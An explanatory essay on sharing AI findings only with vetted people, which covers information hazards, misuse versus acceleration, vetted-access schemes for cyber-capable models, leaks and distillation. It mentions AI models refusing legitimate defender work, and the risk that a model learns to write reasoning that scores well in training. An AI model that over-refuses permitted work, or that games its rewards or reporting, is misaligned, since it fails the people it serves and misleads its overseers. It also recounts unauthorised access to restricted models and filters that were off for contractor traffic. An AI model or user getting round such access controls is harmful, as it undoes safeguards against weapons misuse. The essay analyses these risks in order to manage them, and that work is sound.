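# Why sharing AI findings only with vetted people limits misuse but not acceleration

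## Two reasons for keeping an AI finding back

AI researchers habitually post their papers, code and often whole trained models where anyone can download them, and other groups build on the results. In February 2019, OpenAI broke this habit by declining to release the full version of its language model GPT-2 straight away, citing "concerns about malicious applications". *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research* (Whittlestone and Ovadya, 2019) reports that some researchers supported the decision, while prominent critics thought it was futile or a way to get publicity.

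OpenAI's reason was that someone might use the model to do harm. Developers now also give another reason for holding work back: it would help other companies build more powerful AI sooner, before anyone has adequate safeguards for it. The two reasons are easy to confuse because both lead to something staying unpublished, but they concern different people. Vetted access, a popular compromise, suits the first reason much better than the second. Under vetted access, a developer gives a finding, or the use of a model, only to people or organisations whose identity, affiliation and purpose it has checked.

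### Information hazards

In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an information hazard as a risk that comes from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it. Convergence Analysis notes in *What are information hazards?* that a hazard is only a risk, so a paper can carry one even if no harm ever follows. Such a paper may still be worth publishing.

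The term has since entered official use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) applies it to studies of uplift, which is how much a model adds to what its user could already do. A study of how much AI helps people make a biological weapon might help someone make one, so researchers often measure performance on harmless stand-in tasks, such as culturing low-risk bacteria.

Bostrom sorted information hazards by their effects, and three of his types bear on AI findings:

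- **Enemy hazard:** an enemy obtains information, becomes stronger and so poses a greater threat.
- **Competitiveness hazard:** a competitor obtains information and our own position weakens. Nobody need wish us ill. The rival candidate simply knew more and got the job.
- **Development hazard:** progress in a field creates new capabilities with bad consequences, whatever rivalries happen to exist at the time. Bostrom's example is the physics that made nuclear weapons possible, much of which physicists had pursued for the joy of discovery.

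He also classified hazards by what one person passes to another. In an idea hazard, the general idea is enough to create a risk, even without a detailed specification. Sometimes just showing that something can be done, as with the first atomic bomb, makes others more likely to try it.

One of Bostrom's military examples is close to the present worry about AI. A country is far ahead of its enemies in weapons technology, but its secrets leak faster the further ahead it gets, so it can never keep more than about one generation of weapons to itself. Inventing faster doesn't increase its lead, and both sides get weapons that make war more destructive sooner. Bostrom concluded that such a country might do best to advance as slowly as it can while keeping an acceptable lead.

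### Misuse and acceleration have different dangerous readers

A misuse hazard is the risk that someone who intends harm uses a finding or model to cause it. It is close to Bostrom's enemy hazard. Suppose a researcher works out a method by which a language model can search widely used software for flaws that an intruder could exploit. The people who maintain the software could use the method to repair it. An extortionist could use it to break in, and would gain most if he had no skill of his own, since the method supplies exactly what he lacked. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February by the company that develops the Claude models, describes this kind of person in its treatment of known chemical and biological weapons: "individuals or small groups with limited resources". (The company treats better-funded, expert-backed teams as a separate threat, tied to novel weapons.)

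Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, uses a simple model to explain why an actor's lack of means matters so much. Withholding delays only those who can't build a comparable capability, steal it or buy it through an intermediary. Let λ be the yearly rate at which an actor would find a substitute, and q the capability's usefulness to that actor. The chance that the actor still lacks a substitute after *t* years is e^(−λt), so release adds q × e^(−λt) to what the actor can be expected to have by then. For sophisticated adversaries, Commey assumes a rate of 0.95, which means an average wait of a little over a year. At a horizon of one year, release adds about 39% of the capability's full value for them, because there is a 61% chance they would already have found a substitute. For an opportunist with a rate near zero, the figure is close to 100%.

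The model's rates are assumptions that nobody has measured. The général result, that secrecy hinders weak attackers most, is more robust than the numbers. Secrecy also hinders weak defenders. At the rate of 0.70 that Commey assumes for scattered software maintainers and similar groups, release would give them about half the capability's value at one year, and withholding deprives them of that half.

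An acceleration hazard is the risk that a finding or model speeds up the development of more powerful AI before adequate safeguards exist. It belongs with Bostrom's development hazards. Suppose a technique halves the computing needed to train a model to a given level of ability. A hobbyist with $1,000 to spend on training now gets what $2,000 used to buy, which is still a small model. A company with $1 billion gets what $2 billion used to buy, which may be a model more capable than any in existence. Only the company has the research capacity (the computing power, staff and data) to use the technique to advance AI to a new level.

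When the concern is acceleration, the reader to worry about is a well-resourced developer with ordinary intent. The obvious candidates are the frontier labs, which build models at or near the highest level of capability, and the fast followers close behind them. Their staff want to make a good product or do good science, and they break no law by reading a paper and applying it. Any harm would come from a more powerful system arriving before the methods for controlling it are mature.

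Misuse is the more familiar of the two worries. For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) asked more than 4,000 researchers in mid-2024 to name the one thing that most worried them about AI. Malicious use was the most common answer, at about 11%. Only 3% named existential risk, the danger that people who fear acceleration often have in mind. Acceleration was a more prominent worry in the smaller, more selective set of interviews that Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) report in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, where 20 of 25 researchers placed the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks. The interviewees also worried that AI-assisted progress would speed up in secret, which is a problem for the view that secrecy prevents acceleration.

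The two hazards can also occur together. Distillation is training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. In *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic says that unauthorised distillation has let other developers approach the frontier and release models without proportionate safeguards, and that people could use those models to do serious harm in biology or cybersecurity. On that account, the developer's faster progress leads to misuse by others, even though the developer means no harm.

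### Anthropic's statement on acceleration

Anthropic's February *Risk Report* is unusually direct about the company's own part in the acceleration hazard. Even with its own direct risks under control, Anthropic wrote, "we may be accelerating other AI developers in building powerful AI systems" of similar danger, "without necessarily having commensurate safeguards". According to the report, others may distil its models, obtain its intellectual property through leaks, or study the models to learn how to improve their own. Less directly, Anthropic's commercial success draws investment into the whole industry, and its orders for computing power encourage suppliers to build more.

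Anthropic called these effects "meaningful caveats" to its finding that the risks from its models were low, but it did not claim to know that acceleration is bad on balance. Faster progress leaves less time to study models that are capable enough to be informative but too weak to be very dangerous, and less time for governments to regulate. The company noted that faster progress could also help democracies keep their lead over authoritarian states, and could bring advanced AI before computing hardware becomes plentiful enough to allow even faster progress. Later in 2026, Anthropic leaned further toward slowing down. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* quotes it as saying that an effective slowdown, if possible, would "likely be a good thing".

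Many AI researchers do not regard acceleration as a harm. In the survey reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), 38.4% of respondents said that faster progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic for humanity, while 34.7% chose slower progress and the rest chose the current speed. Avoiding acceleration is therefore a reason to keep a finding back only for those who think that speeding up the development of more powerful AI does harm.

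Anthropic has acted on the concern. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, an outside evaluator, studied how much AI speeds up the company's own research. METR could publish its broadest conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The company described the redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI ...".

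The same redactions also protect a company's business. Information that would speed up a rival would also help it win customers, which Bostrom calls a competitiveness hazard, and an outsider cannot tell from a blacked-out page whether the reason was safety or commercial advantage. Bostrom warned that policies of restricting information have often served special interests. The commercial motive does not refute the safety argument, since the same redaction can serve both purposes, but it makes a company's own claims weak evidence of how large an acceleration hazard is.

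### Sharing a finding and lending a model

Most early discussion of publication in AI asked which information to release. Shevlane (2022) argued in *Structured Access* that this left out half the options, because a trained model is both information and a tool. It is a file that people can inspect, copy and pass on, but people can also use the model without holding the file. Shevlane calls arrangements that allow this use while withholding the file "structured access". Typically the model stays on the developer's servers and users reach it over the internet, as approved customers did with OpenAI's GPT-3.

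Restricting access to a model requires two kinds of control. Use controls determine who may use the model and for what. Controls on modification and reproduction stop users from altering the model or building a copy to get around the use controls. With both in place, the developer can monitor requests, cut off users who break the rules, and withdraw a capability that turns out to be dangerous.

Recipients of a finding cannot unlearn it, and Shevlane points out that nothing guarantees they will keep it to themselves. An author also usually cannot restrict practical knowledge to good uses, since readers end up knowing either too little to use it or enough to use it as they please. Microsoft researchers had this problem with DialoGPT, a chatbot whose replies were often offensive. They published the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text, so users could not use it unless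 they found substitute code online, which then let them use it without restriction.

Publishing a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, is like publishing a finding in that nobody can recall the copies. Commey adds a separate penalty for open release for this reason.

Structured access suits the flaw-finding method well because its discoverer can build the method into a hosted model and screen the users without ever disclosing how it works. Structured access is harder to apply to the cheaper training technique. Shevlane thought that the same principles could extend to the software and hardware used for training, but developers want to use the technique on their own models and machines, so they need to know how it works.

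Hosted access also leaks, because any answer a model gives can be used to train another. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that early evidence suggested new defences had cut the data that distillers harvest by around 90 to 99%. Closing an account stops further harvesting but does not retrieve what the user has already collected.

### From open publication to silence

Researchers have many options between publishing everything and telling no one. Whittlestone and Ovadya separate the decisions of what to release, when, and to whom, which people tend to lump together.

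| Form of release | Who gets what | What the developer still controls |
|---|---|---|
| Open publication | Everyone gets the full finding or the model's weights | Nothing |
| Publication with redactions | Everyone gets the result, without the sensitive detail | The detail, until someone else works it out |
| Delayed release | Everyone gets everything, later | The timing |
| Vetted access to a finding | Checked recipients get the detail | The first circle of recipients, with no means of recall |
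| Vetted access to a hosted model | Checked users get the tool, without the file | Monitoring, limits on use, withdrawal |
| Silence | Nobody outside gets anything | Everything, barring leaks and independent discovery |

Concern about misuse has shaped much of the practice in the middle rows. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), which studies how much language models help people with little biological training, reports aggregate results on the ground that hiding the danger altogether would hamper the response to it, but leaves out operational detail. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) likewise favoured sharing general insights widely and reserving detailed scenarios for trusted technical bodies. Anthropic's Project Glasswing limits access to a model with strong cybersecurity skills to vetted users. Developers can also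 restrict tasks instead of users, as Anthropic did with Claude Fable 5.

Rules written to prevent misuse can fail to cover acceleration. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, proposes four levels for sharing safety research: public, public with redactions, controlled access for vetted parties, and delayed release. Before restricting anything, a committee must complete a form whose first item asks who could misuse the material, how, and on what scale. For the cheaper training technique, the answer might be "nobody in particular", and the committee would have no safety grounds for restricting it. The only other ground Navaie recognises is commercial confidentiality.

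The ladder also has no rung for keeping a finding's existence secret. Navaie requires a public log entry for every restriction, recording the categories of material withheld, so that outsiders can challenge the decision. This is a sensible safeguard against abuse when the material is a weapon recipe, but an entry that reveals the existence of a training technique may already be an idea hazard, since a rival lab that learns there is a cheaper way to train has a good reason to look for it.

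## How sharing with vetted people lowers the risk of misuse

A user who asks an AI model to "find vulnerabilities in my code" may be a programmer fixing a product or an attacker studying software they plan to attack. The request is the same in both cases, so an AI developer that looks only at the wording has to either help the attacker or turn away the programmer. OpenAI used this example in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (February 2026) to explain why it had started vetting people who use its models for security work.

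By the autumn, Anthropic and Google were also giving vetted defenders earlier or less restricted access to strong models than the public got, as Riley reported in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* (2026).

### What an applicant has to show

Clients hire penetration testing firms to break into their networks and report the weak points. Claude's safeguards block much of this work by default, so a small firm that does it can apply for an exemption under Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

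An administrator of the firm's account applies once for the whole organisation. She establishes that she and the firm exist by giving the firm's legal name, address and registration number and proving her own identity with a passport or similar document, and perhaps a live selfie.

The firm must then show that it does the work it describes. A recognised testing accreditation in its own name is enough. Without that or equivalent proof, it needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with professional certificates, and a redacted report, work order or client reference from the past 12 months. Anthropic prefers evidence it can check at the source, such as a public registry, and warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough.

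The firm also has to attest to its own security, including background checks on staff, company-controlled devices and phishing-resistant logins. Unlike the checks against impostors, these requirements address the risk that a thief takes over an approved account and skips the vetting. Anthropic largely takes the applicant's word that it meets them.

Approved applicants get one of three tiers of permission:

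| Tier | Work it allows | Who may apply | Approved users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to break-ins, analysing malicious software, confirming and ranking flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit |
| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, writing programs that exploit flaws | Organisations | Up to 75 |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | Organisations, which Anthropic reviews together with the US government | Up to 25 |

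The tiers differ greatly in what they unlock. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports a test of Claude Opus 5.5 on 50 cybersecurity tasks. For a user with no approval, the safeguards blocked every task at the first prompt. With Defense Access, they blocked 46. With Red Team Access, they blocked none, and the model completed 34, as many as it did without safeguards. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access within two days and on Red Team Access within two weeks. On this test, almost everything an attacker would want requires passing the slower, more demanding check.

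Approval covers only work on the firm's own systems. To serve clients, the firm needs a second approval, under which its staff operate the model and clients see only the finished reports. Extortion, mass destruction of data and physical damage are forbidden at every tier.

Anthropic continues to monitor participants after admitting them. It requires most of them to let it retain their data so that it can look for misuse. Organisations already exempt from retention for its strongest models can stay exempt for internal work, so Anthropic has no stored record of that work to search if it later becomes suspicious. It can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion when it sees activity that breaks its policies. Applicants it has turned down may try again after seven days, which gives another chance both to honest firms that forgot a document and to persistent impostors.

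### Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI's scheme began as a pilot in which individuals could verify their identity automatically, while teams that wanted more permissive models needed an invitation. In April 2026, OpenAI announced in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* that it was expanding the scheme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It also introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 trained to refuse less security work, for those willing to undergo further checks.

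OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) lists participants including banks such as Citi and Goldman Sachs and security companies such as CrowdStrike and Cloudflare. OpenAI also gave GPT-5.4-Cyber to the US and British governments' AI testing bodies so they could evaluate its abilities and safeguards.

OpenAI wanted clear, objective criteria for vetting people that it could increasingly automate. It did not consider it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". Automated checks can admit a volunteer who maintains a small but widely used program, someone a hand-picked list would probably miss. But an impostor can study fixed criteria and try to meet them.

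By May there were three levels of access, and OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows how they differ with an example. A user asks for a program that exploits a published flaw in React, a common toolkit for building websites. Security teams need such programs, called exploits, to confirm that a repair works. The ordinary GPT-5.5 model refuses, and may offer a harmless substitute such as a tool that checks for outdated versions. For a vetted user, the same model writes the exploit and a deliberately vulnerable server to test it on, but declines to aim it at a live internet address. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI offered to a smaller group under stronger verification, also builds the exploit for the live address.

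At that stage, vetted users mainly gained permission rather than skill. OpenAI said GPT-5.5-Cyber was meant to be more willing than GPT-5.5, but not much more capable. The stakes were higher with the later models. In August, OpenAI expanded Daybreak, its programme for defenders, into two tiers. According to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026), Daybreak Blue offered a general model without its system-level cyber guardrails, and Daybreak Red offered a specialised model for validating exploits. OpenAI made the change after defenders complained that leading models refused much of their legitimate work.

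In November, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, which it rates Critical, the top level of its scale for cybersecurity risk. Riley reports that OpenAI first limited the model to selected Daybreak Red customers, whose requests must by default come from approved networks. An early search of the Firefox browser with the model found 81 previously unknown flaws that Mozilla, Firefox's maker, rated high severity. Mozilla has since fixed many of them.

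OpenAI is warier when it can't see what a customer is doing. In April it warned that its permissive models might come with limits for customers who keep no data with OpenAI, or who reach the models through another company's platform. If OpenAI couldn't see how customers used the models, it would have to rely on vetting them before giving them access.

### Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced that it would not make its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, generally available, because the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Instead, it at first gave the model to a chosen group of defenders. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names twelve launch members: Anthropic itself; the technology companies Microsoft, Google, Apple and Amazon Web Services; the chip and network suppliers NVIDIA, Cisco and Broadcom; the security firms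 Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike; the bank JPMorganChase; and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. The vetting therefore admitted a rival developer, Google, which is harmless when the aim is to repair software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access, and Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits.

In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Each had to meet security requirements before it could use the model. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that for most partners, a major attack on their code could affect more than 100 million people. So the list favoured organisations whose repairs would protect many others, as well as ones unlikely to use the model for crime.

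The May update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the partners had found more than ten thousand flaws of high or critical severity after about a month. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing the model, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Claude model. The Hacker News reports that by October, Anthropic had counted at least 129,000 verified flaws of all severities from April to July. That figure came from a survey of only some of the partners, and Anthropic expected the true impact to be at least five times higher.

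It is harder to tell how many flaws anyone has repaired. Anthropic also scans open-source software, which has public code and is often maintained by unpaid volunteers, and publishes a ledger of the results. As of May, it had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed time to design repairs.

The gap between findings and fixes later widened. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), a critique from a security company, counted 37,966 findings in the ledger in early November, with 217 marked as fixed. Since early September, the ledger had gained nearly 12,000 findings but only 15 fixes.

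VulnCheck's figures measure the open-source effort fairly well, but not Glasswing as a whole. Cornelißen points out in *Glasswing* (2026) that the ledger leaves out whatever partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly patch in their own products. Companies can usually repair their own code faster than volunteers, too. The large repairs at Mozilla suggest that the private effort is real, but outsiders can't measure most of it.

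VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only two of 442 catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic, and took this as a sign that the company had exaggerated the danger. But exploitation would also be low if the people who learned of the flaws first were repairing them, so the number doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

Glasswing was always going to be temporary. In June, Anthropic predicted that many other companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months and might release them without safeguards. Vetting gave defenders a head start of roughly that length. In October, Anthropic moved Glasswing's members into the Specialized Access tier of its new scheme.

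### Tiers for a finding about protein design

Both of these schemes give people access to a model, which can be revoked, unlike knowledge of a finding. The best recent attempt to vet the readers of a finding comes from biology.

Companies that make DNA to order use software to compare each order with known dangerous sequences, so that nobody can buy the gene for a toxin. In October 2025, a team that included Microsoft's Bruce Wittmann and Eric Horvitz reported in *Science* that this screening had a weakness. The researchers had used freely available AI tools for protein design to generate more than 70,000 altered versions of 72 harmful proteins on a computer, without making any of them. Many of the altered sequences were different enough from the originals to get past screening programs, though some might still have worked the same way.

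Before publishing, the researchers privately told DNA suppliers and the makers of screening software about the problem, much as a security researcher would warn a software company. The improved software caught about 97% of the versions judged most likely to work.

The published paper describes the weakness and the fix, but the data and code that could help someone get past screening went to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit in Geneva. IBBIS sorts this material into tiers by hazard, from fairly harmless summaries up to working software. Applicants tell IBBIS who they are, where they work and why they want the material. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request, and approved applicants sign an agreement that includes a duty of confidentiality. The arrangement also provides for releasing material once the danger has passed,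 and for another body to take over if IBBIS closes.

The agreement has to take the place of the technical controls that a hosted model would have. If an applicant breaks the agreement, IBBIS can refuse her later requests and perhaps take legal action.

The US government's biosecurity advisers proposed a similar approach for bird flu research in December 2011. Two teams, Ron Fouchier's in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin, had altered the H5N1 virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. The advisers recommended that the journals publish the conclusions without the details needed to repeat the work. Officials would give the details to people with a legitimate need for them, such as those watching for the same mutations in wild viruses.

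Nobody had a system for doing this. The potential readers worked in many countries, and it was unclear who would choose among them or how to keep the details from spreading once hundreds of people had them. A World Health Organization meeting in February 2012 favoured full publication, partly because a workable system would take too long to build. The American advisers reversed their position in March after seeing revised manuscripts, and both papers appeared in full by the end of June. Unlike the flu researchers, the protein-design team had the advantage of a gatekeeper, which it arranged before publishing.

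### When vetting works

These cases suggest three conditions under which vetting is a good answer to a misuse hazard:

- The people who would use the material to do harm are mostly different people from those who would put it to good use.
- Credentials reveal something about intent.
- The vetted readers can reduce the hazard, for instance by repairing the flaw.

Vetting can separate harmful readers from useful ones only if they are different people. For a tool that finds software flaws, they largely are, since the people who maintain web browsers rarely commit extortion. The separation is weaker for government hackers, who may do both defensive and offensive work at the same agency.

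The reduction in misuse also depends on how much the excluded people would have gained from the findings. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) ask whether an attacker would have got the knowledge anyway and whether they could apply it. An attacker who can't use a paper gains nothing from it, and a state laboratory that could have written the paper itself gains little. Publication helps most in a "Goldilocks zone" between these cases, where attackers can use the knowledge but not discover it.

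Who benefits from access depends on the material. A scientific insight mostly helps capable groups that came close to finding it themselves. Finished code helps less capable groups, and a trained model helps people who could not afford to train their own. This is a good reason for IBBIS to guard working software more closely than summaries.

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, novices with access to language models were about four times as accurate on computer-based problems as novices with only the internet. A randomised trial of physical laboratory work found no such benefit. The research group Active Site ran it in mid-2025 with 153 novices, using tasks related to virus production. About 5% of those with models completed the core tasks, against about 7% of those with only the internet, a difference that could easily be chance. Models have improved greatly since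 then, so the trial is weak evidence of what today's models could do. Still, the two studies show that a model can give people the right answers without making them able to carry them out. In such cases, denying people access prevents less harm than their test scores suggest.

Credentials are an imperfect guide to intent, since a passport proves only who someone is. The further requirements are more informative because faking them takes time and money. A criminal could register a company, wait a year and hire two certified testers, but most would look for an easier target. Identification also deters misuse by people who are given access, because Anthropic or the police would know whom to look for.

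Insiders are hard to screen out. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the US Army's own biodefence laboratory, sent the anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001. He died before any trial, and a later scientific review found that the laboratory evidence alone could not settle whether he was responsible. If the FBI was right, he would have passed almost any check of identity, affiliation and purpose.

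Shevlane and Dafoe looked most closely at the condition about reducing the hazard. Software flaws are favourable to defenders because a programmer can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates carry it to users. By contrast, a blueprint for a uranium centrifuge does not help anyone build a better bunker. In 2003, a researcher published a way to derive a building's master key from an ordinary key. Owners had no cheap remedy, because somebody would have had to replace the locks by hand.

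Shevlane and Dafoe warned AI researchers against borrowing the habits of computer security, because much AI misuse exploits ordinary social life, which is harder to patch than code. In one case they describe, criminals imitated a chief executive's voice over the telephone. Such fraud relies on people recognising each other by voice, which a software update can't change.

Glasswing strengthens the case for telling defenders about software flaws first, but it also shows the limits of doing so. When finding flaws took rare skill, patching them was the easy part. Now that a model finds them by the thousand, repair is the slow step, and whoever learns of an unrepaired flaw next could exploit it. Defenders therefore need the extra time, but a head start helps only to the extent that they complete repairs during it, and in open source they have completed few.

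### A worked example

Suppose 1,000 people want to read a finding, and 10 of them intend harm. If the author publishes it openly, all 10 get it. If a gatekeeper instead admits 90% of the 990 well-meaning people and 5% of the malicious ones, 891 well-meaning people get it, and the expected number of malicious readers falls from 10 to 0.5. Assuming every well-meaning reader would do equal good, vetting preserves 90% of the benefit while cutting the expected number of malicious readers by 95%.

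The numbers are invented, but they show that the advantage of vetting comes entirely from admitting malicious readers at a lower rate than everyone else. If credentials were unrelated to intent, the gatekeeper would admit both groups at the same 90% rate. Nine of the 10 malicious readers would get in, and vetting would remove 10% of the danger along with 10% of the benefit.

An expected value of 0.5 malicious people admitted can also sound safer than it is. If the gatekeeper judges each of the 10 malicious applicants independently, the chance of turning them all away is 0.95^10, or about 60%, which leaves about a 40% chance that at least one gets through. Cutting the number of fraudsters with access from 10 to an average of 0.5 is a great success for a tool that helps with petty fraud. But if one person could use the finding as a weapon to kill thousands, a 40% chance of admitting such a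 person is far too high, and the author should consider telling nobody.

The lost benefit may also exceed 10%. The 99 honest people whom the gatekeeper turns away are likely to be newcomers, volunteers and people in countries whose documents it can't easily check. If they look after software that nobody else is watching, turning them away leaves that software exposed. Anthropic's scheme partly addresses this problem by letting individual researchers and open-source maintainers apply for its lowest tier.

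### Leaks

Vetting assumes that the material stays with the people who passed. It often hasn't.

In February 2023 Meta began sending the weights of LLaMA, a family of language models, to researchers whose applications it approved. This vetting kept the weights from the general public for about a week, until someone posted them on the message board 4chan and copies spread across the internet. Within weeks, outside programmers had adapted the smaller models to follow instructions and run on ordinary laptops.

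People outside the intended audience gained access to Mythos Preview even sooner, though the model file itself did not leak. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg report that a handful of people in a private online chat were using the model on the day Anthropic announced it. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group guessed the model's location with the help of information that hackers had earlier taken from Mercor, an AI training company. They reportedly did not use the model for cyberattacks. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a vendor's systems.

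David Lindner, a security executive, told Fortune that something like this "was bound to happen", because thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access. Each addition to a list makes a leak more likely, and Glasswing's list has since grown to several times its original size.

The largest failure, which took longer to discover, involved people Anthropic employs through outside vendors to talk to its models and rate the answers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports the company's August disclosure that the filters that stop Claude from helping with biological weapons did not run on this traffic from May 2025 to April 2026. Roughly 50,000 people had access and produced about 133 million exchanges. The vendors vetted these people, but many vendors had no screening that could stop even the less sophisticated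 attackers Anthropic worries about. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the logging that would have flagged suspicious conversations.

Anthropic reviewed the transcripts with another model, which flagged 1,197 as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of these, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate tests of the safeguards. Staff read the 62 and a sample of the tests and found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have had both harmless and harmful uses. This is reassuring about those 11 months, but less so about the system. Anthropic itself thought the discovery made it more likely that there were similar problems it didn't know about.

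In both of Anthropic's cases, the weak point was a contractor, and the elaborate checks on customers did not help. A developer gains little by asking a penetration-testing firm for a year-old business registration if a stranger can get the same model by taking a job with a vendor.

The more likely leaks like these are, the less vetting helps. In the worked example, if there is a 20% chance that the finding escapes and reaches all 10 malicious readers, the expected number of them who get it is 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 0.5, or 2.4. At a 50% chance, it is 5.25. That is still better than the 10 who would get it through open publication, but vetting then prevents only about half the harm and still turns away honest people. If a leak is nearly certain, the author may as well publish openly so that every defender can start work at once.

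The calculation treats a leak as all or nothing, which is too pessimistic for a hosted model. The group that reached Mythos Preview could use the model but didn't have its weights, so Anthropic could in principle cut them off, which Meta could not do once LLaMA's weights had leaked. Anthropic did cut off access in a separate incident in April, when contractors exploited a flaw to use models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview. The flaw had been open for several weeks, but Anthropic contained the incident within 90 minutes of learning about it.

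Vetting can also limit misuse even if the findings eventually leak. A list of flaws in Firefox is dangerous on the day someone compiles it, but nearly worthless to an attacker once Mozilla has shipped the repairs and users have installed them.

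## Why the same vetting does little against acceleration

A better way of training AI models doesn't lose its value over time as a list of software flaws does. A lab that learns how to halve the computing needed for training can use the technique in every later model. A discoverer who fears acceleration but still wants serious researchers to have the technique might share it through a gatekeeper like those Anthropic, OpenAI and IBBIS use.

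Vetting works against misuse under three conditions, none of which holds for acceleration: the harmful and useful readers are different people, credentials are some evidence of intent, and the vetted readers can reduce the hazard.

### The useful reader is also the dangerous one

Much safety research changes how the strongest models behave only if a company that trains them applies it. Anthropic's training faults are an example. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) describes the company's August disclosure that models' written reasoning had leaked into how training rewards were calculated, in at least 2.7% of training episodes for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. This matters for safety because a model may learn to write reasoning that scores well, even if it doesn't reflect what the model is doing.

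If an outside researcher invented a tool that traces what influenced each reward, a frontier lab could use it to find leaks. The lab could also find and remove rewards that teach the model nothing, and so get a more capable model from the same computing power. A university group with no large training run has no leaks of this kind to fix. The people who would use the tool to make the model safer therefore work at the company that would use it to build faster, and they may be the same engineers.

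Some safety findings pose this problem much less. A test of whether a finished model will help someone make a poison does little to help a lab train the next one. But the closer a finding is to the training process, the harder it is to separate its safety use from its other uses.

AI researchers expect rival labs to benefit from access to models that can do AI research. Of the 20 people who gave Field and colleagues a clear answer, half expected labs to keep such models for internal use, and only a fifth expected public release. The most common reason for keeping them internal, which came up in 12 of the 25 interviews, was that release could speed up competitors. Those interviewees were mostly describing a commercial motive, but it depends on the same premise as the safety worry, that rival labs could use the model effectively.

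### Credentials track research capacity

A gatekeeper for the training technique could adapt the checks that Anthropic applies to penetration testers. It might ask for a registered organisation, a record of published work, qualified staff and secure computers. A frontier lab would pass more easily than any other applicant. A student with no affiliation might fail every check, although she could hardly speed up AI with the few chips she can afford to rent. The checks would therefore admit the applicants with the most research capacity.

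Unlike a criminal, a frontier lab does not have to lie about its purpose to pass vetting. It can truthfully say that it wants to train better models, which is lawful and ordinary but is also how sharing the findings would accelerate AI development.

The discoverer needs to know whether the lab would show restraint, for instance by not using the technique until safeguards are ready. No public registry records this. A lab's safety record is some evidence of it, but choosing labs by their safety records is different from checking that they are legitimate.

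### Recipients can't patch the hazard away

Sometimes a defender doesn't need direct access to the dangerous tool. Anthropic argues in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* that the riskiest behaviour happens when users have direct access to a model. It therefore built Mythos 5 into security products that may give a customer only a patch or an alert. This makes the customer's software safer without giving the customer a chance to steer the model toward an attack.

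The training technique produces a more capable model, which is what the discoverer was worried about, so it has no harmless output of this sort. A head start also has the opposite effect. If Mozilla learns of a flaw a month before criminals do, it can use that time to repair it, whereas a lab that learns of a cheaper training method a month before everyone else can use the time to build a more capable model.

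The closest equivalent to a patch is a technical safeguard. Cheaper training also makes safety experiments cheaper, so a lab might run more of them. Suppose that at the present pace a dangerous system is four years away, the technical safeguards for it are five years away, and an adequate law is three years away. If a new training technique doubles the speed of both capabilities and safety research, the system arrives in two years and the safeguards in two and a half. The period without safeguards shrinks from a year to six months. But the technique doesn't speed up legislation, so the law now arrives a year after the system instead of a year before it.

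Whether this trade is good depends on how the lab divides its effort and how much one expects of governments. The lab faces more uncertainty than a programmer patching a known flaw, because she can test whether her fix works, while the lab is preparing for a system that nobody has built.

### The 1,000 readers again

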